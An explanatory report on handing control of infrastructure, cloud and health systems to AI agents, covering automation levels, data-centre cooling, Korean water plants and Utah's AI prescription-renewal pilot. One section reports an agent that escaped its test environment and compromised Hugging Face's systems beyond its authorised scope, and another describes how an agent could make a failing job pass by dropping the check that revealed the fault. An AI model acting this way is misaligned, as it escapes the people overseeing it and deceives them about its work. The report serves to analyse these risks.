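# AI agents in control of infrastructure and health systems: how delegation could fail

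## What it means to delegate control to an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model (a program that is trained on text and writes text in reply), that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools and with little human direction. A tool can be anything the model can operate through software, such as a database, a hospital's ordering system or the settings of a pump. Organisations first used language models to answer questions and draft documents. They have since begun to let agents act, as well as advise, in systems that people depend on, including medical prescribing, power, water, transport and the computing that supports them. Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to act on it. The study of how delegation can fail, and how people can stay in charge, draws on decades of work on automation and on recent AI research.

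### One prescription, four arrangements

A patient who takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure is about to run out. Someone has to check the recent readings, the kidney tests and the patient's other medicines, then send an order to the pharmacy. Software can show the doctor that the supply ends on Friday and that the last few readings were normal. It can also recommend a renewal at the same dose, or prepare the order and send it once the doctor approves. Or it can read the record, decide and send the order on its own. The state of Utah has trialed this last arrangement.

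Control is the power to decide what a system does next. A doctor who receives information or a recommendation from software still makes the decision. A doctor who approves an order prepared by software can refuse it, but the software has already influenced the choice. When the software sends the order without a doctor's approval, the clinic has delegated the decision, even though the patient may get the same tablets in each case.

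Effective control, unlike formal control, requires that a person be able to notice and understand what a system does, and change it in time. A doctor can have formal control of a system without effective control, and much of the difficulty with agents comes from that gap.

### The control loop and the person's place in it

Engineers describe a controlled process as a loop. A thermostat senses the temperature of a room, decides whether it is below the setting, acts by switching on the heating, and observes the result, which becomes its next reading. Prescribing is a slower loop, in which a clinician reads the patient's record, chooses a drug and dose, places the order, and checks the patient's blood pressure some weeks later. An AI agent with tools also runs such a loop, for example when it restarts a service or changes the settings of a computing job. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural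 Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026), written from the perspective of computing operations at a US national laboratory, observes that people who know AI only as a chat window tend to miss this.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without routine human involvement. The first two are easy to tell apart when the person does not respond, because an action awaiting approval stops while a supervised action goes ahead.

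In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) match these positions to kinds of work in critical infrastructure. They leave people out of the loop where nobody could react fast enough, as in balancing electrical load within milliseconds. They put a person on the loop for predictive maintenance and steady operation, and in the loop for restoring service, where an error could do major harm. For crises they add a position they call human in command, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the points at which the system must escalate a decision. One facility may use several of these positions at once or switch between them. They base the scheme on standards and earlier literature, and do not test whether people perform well in the positions it gives them.

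This vocabulary is awkward to apply to agents because it depends on decisions happening at recognisable moments. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each item would save her no time, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she may find out too late that a string of small replies has added up to a breach of confidence. They use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Of these, monitoring is what people do worst over long periods, and more autonomy leaves less room for it. Baum and colleagues therefore want supervisors to do more of their work before the agent starts and after it finishes.

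### Levels and functions of automation

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Later authors reworded the scale, and the table applies their version to the prescription.

| Level | The computer's part in the renewal |
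|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the doctor decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options: renew, change the dose, change the drug, stop |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the doctor approves |
| 6 | Gives the doctor a limited time to object, then carries it out |
| 7 | Renews, then always tells the doctor |
| 8 | Renews, and tells the doctor only if asked |
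| 9 | Renews, and tells the doctor only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the doctor |

The step from level 5 to level 6 moves the doctor from being in the loop to being on the loop. At levels 8 and 9, a doctor could in principle still step in, but has little chance to do so in time, because they learn of a renewal only if they ask or if the software decides to tell them.

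A single level of automation can understate how much work a machine does. Software that gathers every reading from a patient's home monitor, plots the trend and flags a missed dose sits at level 1 if it proposes nothing, even though it has automated much of the work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by splitting the work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A clinic can automate the gathering of readings almost fully, leave the choice of drug to a doctor, and have a machine in the pharmacy pack the tablets. With an undersea arm, a person can watch and decide while the machine carries out the movement.

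The profiles differ because the functions require different abilities and carry different risks. A misread gauge does no harm until somebody acts on it, and a person may catch the error first. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a doctor may still choose the drug, but base that choice on evidence that software has gathered and sorted.

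### Where software meets machinery

A prescribing system is office computing that stores and sends records, and a pharmacist and a patient must both act before an order affects the patient's body. Much of the power, water and transport sectors instead runs on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and operate physical equipment such as valves, breakers and pumps. NIST, the US standards institute, says that operational technology is found in every kind of critical infrastructure. Its examples include building automation, transport systems and systems that control physical access.

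In a water tank's control system, a sensor measures the level, and a controller, which is a small rugged computer beside the pump, continually compares the reading with a set value and starts or stops the pump automatically. A network carries the readings from many such sites to a control room, where operators watch screens, answer alarms and change the set values. Many plants add a separate safety system used only to shut the equipment down in an emergency. An agent could be placed at any of these layers, but the control room is the natural place for one because the work there consists of reading, judging and typing. From there, an agent could control a pump by changing the controller's set value.

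Operational technology also has different priorities from office computing. Keeping the process available usually ranks above keeping its data secret, according to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), a summary of NIST's guidance. An office that suspects a fault can often disconnect a server and restore yesterday's files, but a water utility cannot switch off supply while it investigates, and restoring a backup will not repair a burst main. When an agent controls operational technology, stopping the system and undoing the change, two familiar remedies from software, may therefore be dangerous or impossible.

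### How agents differ from older automation

Machines have long acted without a human approving each action. A protective relay measures the current in a power line and opens a breaker when the current stays too high for too long. It does this without human involvement because a fault can wreck equipment before anyone reads the alarm. An autopilot holds the height and heading that a pilot has selected. An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose within set limits.

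Agents are new because they work out their own steps from a goal and a set of tools, not because they act alone. A relay can only trip or not trip, and engineers can test it across the range of currents it will meet. DeBardeleben describes an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a large computer and can read the logs, change the settings and run the job again. It could make the job finish by correcting the fault, but also by loosening the numerical tolerance or dropping the check that revealed the fault. Nobody wrote those actions into a rule, so nobody could test each one beforehand.

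The boundary between an AI agent and a device that follows a fixed rule, such as a relay, is a matter of degree. If a clinic lets its agent only renew a prescription at the same dose or refer the patient to a doctor, the agent has as few possible outputs as a relay, but it is still hard to predict which one it will choose from a patient's notes. A fixed rule can also be unsafe. A relay with the wrong setting can cut off customers on a healthy line, though an engineer can at least find that setting and correct it.

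### What people hand over

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegation from splitting a job into parts. Delegation, as the paper defines it, also involves transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, setting roles and boundaries, making the intent clear, and giving the parties some basis for trust. The paper separates atomic execution, in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which the agent may divide up the objective and set its own goals along the way. For example, sending one approved order is atomic execution, while keeping a clinic's patients supplied with their medicines is open-ended delegation.

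Tomašev and colleagues describe tasks by eleven characteristics, three of which matter most for infrastructure and health: how serious a failure would be, whether the result can be undone, and how easily it can be checked. A pharmacy can cancel a prescription until the patient takes the tablets. A second reader can check the dose against the record in a minute, but it may take weeks to learn whether the drug was the right one. Tomašev and colleagues would delegate a task only when someone can verify the outcome precisely, and would divide it further until that is possible. This rule suits software, where a test can pass or fail, but much of medicine is harder to divide into parts that can be verified this way.

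Agents can also delegate to other agents. A hospital's agent might pass a stock query to a supplier's agent, which passes part of it to a third agent, and no doctor could follow the whole chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority.

DeBardeleben questions whether an agent can accept accountability. A nurse knows that she could lose her job or licence for misusing the authority a hospital delegates to her, and this affects how she acts beforehand. An agent has no career to lose. Its operators can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, but those are repairs, and the people and institutions around it bear the consequences of its errors. One reply is that autopilots and medical devices bear no consequences either, and that society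 holds their makers and users responsible. DeBardeleben accepts most of this, but adds that the organisation must exercise its responsibility through preventive controls before the agent acts, because otherwise it can respond only after the harm. This view, that a hospital can transfer authority to an agent while accountability stays with people, is the more convincing one for present systems.

Baum and colleagues identify another difference between delegating to a person and delegating to an agent. A manager can ask an employee whether she sees why a task matters and correct her if she does not, and professional training has already taught her much that nobody wrote down. A conversation with an agent may not correct its behaviour in the same way, so the person who delegates has to state purposes that a colleague would have taken for granted.

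### Control on paper and control in effect

A doctor might approve every renewal the software recommends without reading it. Her clinic would still operate at level 5 on the ten-level scale, and its records would still show a human decision behind each order. Baum and colleagues use a test from the philosophy of control, under which behaviour tracks a reason if it would have been different had the reason been different. If the patient's last blood test had shown failing kidneys, a doctor who read the file would have held the order back, but this doctor would still have signed it. Her approval doesn't depend on anything about the patient, so the software has control.

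Tomašev and colleagues call what she has left nominal authority. They warn against the "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for the position of a person who has no meaningful control over an outcome and is there to absorb the liability. People drift into that position partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. The design of the job can also put them there. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

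A doctor who signs orders without reading them may still be in control. She may have written the rules for renewal, chosen the test results that send a case to her, and read a sample of finished orders every week. She would then have real control before and after each decision, and her signature would add nothing to it.

An agent can also have control without any authority to act. Suppose that a power line has failed and an agent recommends a series of switching operations. The operator has forty seconds before the next line overloads, and a proper check would take ten minutes. Formally, the agent only advises, at level 4. But the operator can only follow the advice unchecked or let the second line fail, so in effect the agent decides what the system does next. If waiting is safe, refusing does little harm, and even an operator who cannot judge the advice keeps a usable veto. Sharma and Pursiainen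 note that a steady stream of alerts and recommendations can itself overload operators and delay their responses, so operators may run out of time to check even without an emergency. A regulator could not tell from the term "decision support" in a contract whether the operator has control, and would need to know how long a check takes and how long the operator has.

### Control handed over and control seized

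Agents have also taken control that nobody gave them. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, an agent escaped its test environment and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to DeBardeleben, Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and no person directed the individual steps. The agent had exceeded its authorised scope, meaning the actions it was allowed to take and the data and systems it was allowed to use.

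This report is about control that people hand over to AI agents. A prescribing agent that renews the wrong drug with valid credentials is acting within its scope, and a security team watching for intruders would see an ordinary order. Cases of seized control are relevant when they show what an agent does with access, and the July incident shows something of this kind. In DeBardeleben's reading, the agent never abandoned its assignment. OpenAI had set the objective, reduced the model's refusals and relied on containment that failed, and the agent kept pursuing the objective outside the containment.

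## Which systems agents are likely to control first

Hospitals and water companies delegate particular jobs, and some are far easier to give to an agent than others. Six factors explain much of the order in which agents are likely to take them on: whether staff already do the work through software, whether anyone can undo an error, how quickly a decision is needed, how scarce staff are, what it costs to review each action, and what the law permits.

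The models' ability also matters, though perhaps less than one might expect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, measured how long its coding agent worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The longest stretches nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily and did not jump when a new model came out. Anthropic concludes that people give the models less autonomy than the models could handle. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but ability alone would not easily explain such steady growth.

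### What favours delegation and what holds it back

Work that staff already do through software is the easiest to hand over to an agent, because the agent can use the same commands and nobody has to install a sensor or a motor. Software engineering made up nearly half of almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) that Anthropic sampled from its customers' traffic. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up a few percent at most. The sample covers only one provider and overweights jobs with many small steps, such as coding, so programming's share of all deployments may well be smaller.

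Errors in software are also easier to undo than errors in machinery or medicine. Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample appeared irreversible. Claude itself judged each action separately, so the figure would miss a series of small reversible steps that together do lasting harm.

AI agents are most likely to gain control first over decisions that recur every few minutes. A system that resets cooling equipment every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and an engineer could check any one of them but probably wouldn't check them all. Neither a language model nor a person can make a decision within milliseconds, so decisions that fast are better left to a relay. When a decision can wait for days, a person has time to check it.

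Reviewing the agents' work then becomes the main burden. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and in 67% on complex ones, where there are more steps to approve. New users of its coding agent let it run without approving anything in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Most of these people were writing software, though, and could often test within minutes whether a change worked, which a nurse or grid operator may not be able to do.

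A shortage of staff gives an organisation another reason to delegate. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by South Korea's public water company, lists regional depopulation and the country's changing population among the reasons for AI-run plants. But operators are also the people who could supervise the system or take over from it, so the places with the worst shortages may be the least able to delegate safely.

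The law slows the delegation of some jobs to agents much more than others. Restarting a server requires no licence, but most places allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewal is an exception. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the EU's AI Act does not prohibit fully automated operation of infrastructure. It will, however, require that people can oversee high-risk systems, including safety components in road traffic and in water, gas and electricity supply.

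### An inferred order for eight jobs

The table applies the six factors to eight jobs. The order is an inference from the factors, and no survey has established it. The table covers only agents built on language models. Older kinds of automation are already used for some of the jobs in the lower rows.

| Place | Job | Favours early delegation | Holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud and network operations: restarting services, installing updates, changing settings | All the work is in software; engineers can often restore an earlier state; constant small tasks make review costly | One change can reach many services |
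| 2 | Hospital paperwork: letters, billing codes, forms | High volume; staff want relief from it; a clerk can correct a form | Errors in the record can affect later care; privacy law |
| 3 | Maintenance planning | There are days in which to check a plan; most errors cost money first | A missed fault can damage equipment; people still do the repairs |
| 4 | Prescription renewal at the same dose | Routine work with few possible outcomes; clinicians are short of time | Licensing law; the patient may take the drug before anyone sees the error |
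| 5 | Water treatment: setting doses and flows | Decisions recur every few minutes; sensors report the result | Errors can affect public health; plants run old and varied equipment |
| 6 | Patient triage: deciding who needs care first | Long queues and too few staff | A missed emergency may be impossible to undo; the key sign may not be in the record |
| 7 | Grid dispatch: deciding which power stations run, and at what output | Frequent decisions that already rely on calculation | Errors can spread across a region; specialised software already does much of the calculation |
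| 8 | Emergency shutdown | The decision must come fast | Simple, testable devices already do it; both a missed and a needless shutdown can do harm |

Neighbouring rows in the table could easily change places, but the placements at the two ends are more certain. For example, prescription renewal might overtake maintenance planning if more states followed Utah, and a rural clinic with no doctor on site might delegate triage before a city delegates control of its water system.

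Emergency shutdown comes last even though it needs the fastest decision, because the devices that already do it are faster than an agent and easier to test. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies advised that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. Their guidance also lists established and potential uses of AI at each layer of an industrial site. It places predictive models near the equipment, and language models and agents mostly in the business offices. That fits the order given here, although the list only gives examples and does not count installations.

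### Data-centre cooling, the early precedent

Google moved from taking AI advice on data-centre cooling to letting AI control it several years before language-model agents existed. A data centre turns most of its electricity into heat, which operators remove with pumps, chillers and cooling towers whose settings affect one another. DeepMind (2016), Google's AI laboratory, reported that a machine-learning system had cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a test on a live data centre. That system made recommendations, and operators decided whether to carry them out.

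Two years later Google let the software control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how this worked. Every five minutes the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions whose effects it was uncertain about, then chose the one predicted to use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. It sent the instruction to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a separate set of limits before carrying it out. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rules.

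The operators themselves had prompted the change from recommendations to direct control. They told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they wanted the savings without the manual work. Energy savings can't have been the whole reason, because direct control reportedly saved about 30% on average, less than the 40% in the earlier test. Gamble and Gao write that they deliberately kept the system within a narrower range of settings and gave up some savings for safety. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, and both come from the company. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the algorithm was managing cooling at several sites by itself.

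Other buildings followed slowly. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports trials with the building-management company Trane that cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at another. One site was a university campus, and the other combined a shopping centre with restaurants, flats and a clinic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that these were two field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". In reinforcement learning, software learns to make better choices from a numerical reward, in this case for using less energy. The developers had to train the system on past data, because letting it experiment freely on an occupied building would have been costly and unsafe.

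Suppliers now offer such control more widely. Jim Gao, who co-wrote the 2018 account, runs Phaidra, which sells AI cooling control. Phaidra has announced "agentic liquid cooling" with the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Applied Digital. Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, surveyed suppliers for *The Vendor Perspective* (2026) and found that 37% offered AI features and another 25% were developing them. Cooling and energy management were the leading uses. The other 38% had no plans for AI features, and low customer demand was one of their main reasons.

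The customers' answers explain this. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) asked 613 respondents which operational decisions they would leave to an adequately trained AI system. Most would let it analyse sensor data and alarms (71%) and handle predictive maintenance (65%). Only 31% would let it change equipment settings within fixed ranges, which is roughly what Google did in 2018. That share was down from 35% a year earlier. Only 16% would let it reconfigure electrical and mechanical equipment. An analyst at the institute told Dubie, who reported the results for Network World, that many operators were "nowhere near" handing over a lot of control tasks.

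In these answers, as in the table, maintenance ranks well ahead of direct control. The answers also show that one company's success does not settle the question for others. Google owned the buildings and the software, kept the savings, and had its own AI laboratory to correct the system. An ordinary operator would buy the system from a supplier and answer to its own customers for any failure. It also could not easily predict the benefit. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would achieve. The industry still cites Google's 2016 result as its benchmark.

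### Water treatment in South Korea

South Korea has gone further with physical control than the fifth row of the table suggests. K-water's system sets valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules across eight treatment processes, from raw water intake to filtration and ozone treatment. According to Shin, it recalculates these settings every one to five minutes.

Dosing shows how the operators' job has changed. Plants add a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and sink, and the right amount depends on the state of the incoming water. Operators used to test a sample in the laboratory, compare it with a reference table and set the dose by hand, which took more than half an hour after a sudden change such as heavy rain. The AI system at Hwaseong reads the water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity as they change, assigns the water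 to one of ten types, then predicts the dose and applies it. Tokyo's water service sent visitors to the plant, and Tokyo Metropolitan Government notes that "human involvement is minimal" in setting the dose rates. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) also sent visitors, and it too describes AI as running the plant's major processes.

The system is in service. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports a successful pilot at Hwaseong in April 2022 and a plan to equip 43 plants by the end of 2024. In October 2025, Shin listed 43 plants as established. People still work at Hwaseong, in teams of four according to the Tokyo notes. Neither Shin nor K-water's page gives any information on who may override a dose, how quickly they could do it, or how often anyone has. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether the operators have effective control.

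K-water automates some tasks more than others. Its page describes software that turns pumps on and off, but the energy system "suggests" operating plans and the maintenance system suggests causes for a fault. Maintenance may still save more money. Of the $6.79 million that K-water says it saves each year, $3.15 million comes from cheaper inspections and $1.94 million from using fewer chemicals.

Other Korean projects are at different stages. Daejeon announced that an automatic coagulant system would be in full operation from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reported in December 2025 that a state research institute had demonstrated autonomous treatment control, so this technology counts as on trial.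 Busan has only announced its autonomous plant, with construction scheduled to begin in the second half of 2026 and expected to finish in 2029.

K-water's controller is not an agent that writes its own plan. It relies mostly on combinations of decision trees, a form of machine learning much older than language models, and each part produces a narrow set of outputs, such as a dose or a valve opening. The Korean plants therefore don't contradict the order in which agents are likely to gain control of systems, but they show that this order doesn't hold for AI in general. For narrow systems, good sensors and a steady physical process seem to matter more than whether the work began in an office.

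Language models may come into such plants by setting the targets that the existing controllers pursue. K-water announced a collaboration with OpenAI on 24 October 2025 that includes frameworks for autonomous plant operations, according to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025). *K-water AI-first Strategy* (Park, 2025) sets out a stepwise expansion of unmanned operation. So far these are only an announcement and a plan, but a language model that set the controllers' targets would influence every dose without calculating any of them.

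### Cloud operations, telecoms, power and transport

Agents already do some of the work listed in the first row of the table. The activities Anthropic identified in its customers' traffic include installing fixes on live web applications and checking the health of computer systems. On scales from 1 to 10, the health checks scored higher than the fixes for autonomy (8.0 against 4.8) and lower for risk (1.1 against 3.6). Across all activities, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. However, Anthropic could not always tell a live system from a simulation, and it could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work afterwards.

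Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, writes in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* that Google's AlphaEvolve agent recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. She does not say who approved the changes, so it is unclear whether the agent controlled any systems or only advised the engineers.

Telecoms should resemble cloud operations, since engineers run a network largely by changing settings in software. But a bad change can cut the connection that engineers would use to reverse it.

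Ewbank writes that AI systems are managing energy distribution, but she names no utility and gives no count. Sharma and Pursiainen describe drones and robots that inspect transmission towers, pipelines and wind farms. These machines move by themselves but do not decide where the power goes. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical transmission company whose AI assistant sorts incidents, plans maintenance and recommends switching actions, but an operator still carries out the switching. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities, but specialised driving software controls them, much as specialised software controls the Korean plants.

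Water and data centres provide most of the evidence for and against this order. For telecoms, power and transport, the order is still a prediction. Finding a grid operator that already lets a language-model agent dispatch power stations would be a good reason to revise it.

### The cyber agencies' claim of May 2026

Government agencies have described agents as more widespread than these cases suggest. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published joint guidance on adopting agents. They wrote in its opening that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities. In its announcement, CISA (2026) also described agents as increasingly part of mission-critical environments.

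The guidance gives no figure or citation for the statement. Its worked examples all come from office computing, with one agent that approves purchases, one that sorts customers' support requests and one that installs updates on company devices. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with mission-critical work unless many organisations have already gone beyond that advice.

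A modest version of the claim has some support. Thapa and colleagues, citing earlier literature, also describe advanced AI as increasingly common in operational environments, and the agencies may know of deployments that they cannot make public. The claim is easy to believe if "critical infrastructure" means the organisations that run it, because a water company whose agent approves invoices would then count. There is much less public evidence that agents control pumps, breakers or treatment. Anthropic's traffic was heavily concentrated in software, and most data-centre operators told Uptime that they would not let AI change equipment settings.

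Nobody has published the counts that would settle the matter: how many utilities and hospitals run agents, how many of those agents can change a system as well as read from it, how many act without approval, how many connect to operational technology, and how often staff have overridden them. Justifying the word "increasingly" would require the same counts at two dates. Until an agency or regulator collects them, the claim is an informed judgement by people who may have seen more than they can disclose, and it can't serve as a measure of how far delegation has gone.

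### Control through the computing underneath

An agent that runs a hospital's servers doesn't prescribe anything, but if it shuts down the ordering system on a busy evening, doctors can't send prescriptions electronically and staff have to use paper and the telephone. A water utility can lose its service in a similar way. Suppose an agent cleaning up user accounts removes one that looks unused but that carried readings from the pumping stations to the control room. The pumps would keep to their last settings, but the operators could no longer see the tank levels. They would have to send people out to check, or stop the supply as a precaution.

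A hospital or utility that lets an agent run its cloud and network operations may also give it the power to interrupt the control of valves and the care of patients, which the table places later. This is a serious objection to the table's order, which puts cloud and network operations first because engineers can easily undo errors there. The cyber agencies' example of an updating agent shows how this could happen in routine work. Their imagined organisation gives the agent broad permission to alter files on its devices so that it can install patches. Thapa and colleagues add that shared software, common models and data links can carry a failure between organisations along routes that do not appear on a map of pipes and cables. A hospital that rents computing may also depend on a data-centre cooling controller that its managers have never heard of.

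An agent with indirect control of a service may be able to stop it without being able to direct it. For example, one that manages servers could shut off a control room's screens, but it could not readily choose a chlorine dose unless its permissions also reached the treatment system. Local controllers and any separate safety system can keep working when the office network fails. How much this protects a site depends on how well it has separated its office and plant networks, and on whether its staff can work without the screens.

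The objection therefore leaves the order of jobs largely intact but undermines the reason for treating the first job as safe. Engineers may restore a server in twenty minutes, but a patient who needed an urgent drug during that time may not recover fully. Reversibility has to be measured by the service people receive, not by the servers that support it. By that measure, "cloud and network operations" is too broad for one row. A hospital could reasonably let an agent restart, at any hour, the computer that holds its canteen menus, but require an engineer's approval before the agent restarts the one that carries its drug orders.

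## Delegated decisions in health care

In January 2026 Utah announced the first state-approved programme in the United States that lets an AI system legally take part in renewing prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, whose chatbot answers health questions and can connect users to a doctor by video. Utah permits the software to decide on a renewal and send it to the pharmacy on its own, but Doctronic had not reached that stage by August 2026. A doctor still had to approve every renewal before it was sent, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation.

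### What Utah allowed

A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive particular rules, such as licensing requirements, for a company and monitor how its product performs. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title, runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to a year. During that time, Doctronic's software may authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents, and the state's licensing division will not pursue the company for unlicensed practice.

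The division also promised not to act against a doctor who is the named prescriber on a renewal but only relies on the software and never deals with the patient. A doctor's name on such a renewal is therefore no evidence that a doctor made the decision. Patients who are harmed can still sue, and federal law and privacy law still apply.

The agreement lists 192 drugs. They include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives, blood thinners and vitamin E. The list excludes controlled substances and injected drugs. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

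### From the identity check to the pharmacy

A patient who wants a renewal first acknowledges a notice that the service uses AI and that the state will take complaints about it. An outside company checks the patient's identity. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and matches the name. Next it queries Surescripts, a national network with records of filled prescriptions. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

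If the records match, the chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has noticed side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that were due. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription or refers the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any stage. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can send it back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

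The doctor who first prescribed the drug gets no alert. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that patients are responsible for telling their doctors. The company does report each renewal to Surescripts, so a clinic connected to that network could find it.

Much of what the software knows about a patient's health comes from the patient. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed what a full health record can add to a pharmacy history: kidney and liver tests, blood pressure over time, a new diagnosis or pregnancy, or a hospital's note that it stopped the drug. Drug Topics (2026) published the objection that the software, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug.

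The office considered making access to patients' records compulsory but decided against it, because by one estimate 22% of Utah's adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule would shut out many of the people the service is meant to help. The office also pointed out that doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals with little review, and that Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a doctor. But it conceded that these points did not fully justify its decision, because past test results matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and that it note the reason when they decline.

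The same memorandum shows how hard it is to draw up a safe list of drugs. The office wrote that the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but a few pages later it proposed that Doctronic have current laboratory results before renewing three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a recent blood test for people on the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. These precautions are sensible, but the state proposed them four months after the launch, partly because members of its medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns in public.

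### When doctors stop checking first

The agreement moves doctors' review from before the renewal to after it, and then reduces it to a sample.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal | Before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

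*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug during the first phase, but the signed agreement applies this check to the first 250 patients in total. The state's list has nine classes, so a separate count for each would require up to 2,250 checks. With 250 patients spread over 192 drugs, doctors may see some drugs once or not at all before the first phase ends, which limits what the phase can prove.

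Besides meeting the condition on patient numbers, Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no required score, so officials will have to judge when doctors can stop checking first.

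The second phase may also have changed. The agreement calls for doctors to review every case in that phase, but Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, reported in August that Doctronic would sample 10% of them. The office's director can amend the protocol in writing, but the report could also be mistaken. A 10% sample would make the second phase look much like the third.

### The first five months

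Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both describe a data sheet that Utah published on the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Doctors judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest too cautious.

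Out of every 100 requests, doctors accepted the software's renewal in about 66 and wanted more information in about 6. They agreed with escalating about 19 and thought escalating about 9 was unnecessary. Neither publication gives the number of cases, so the 9% judged unnecessary could be five cases or fifteen. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and a pilot still in its first phase should have had no more than 250 patients, though some came back to renew a second or third drug.

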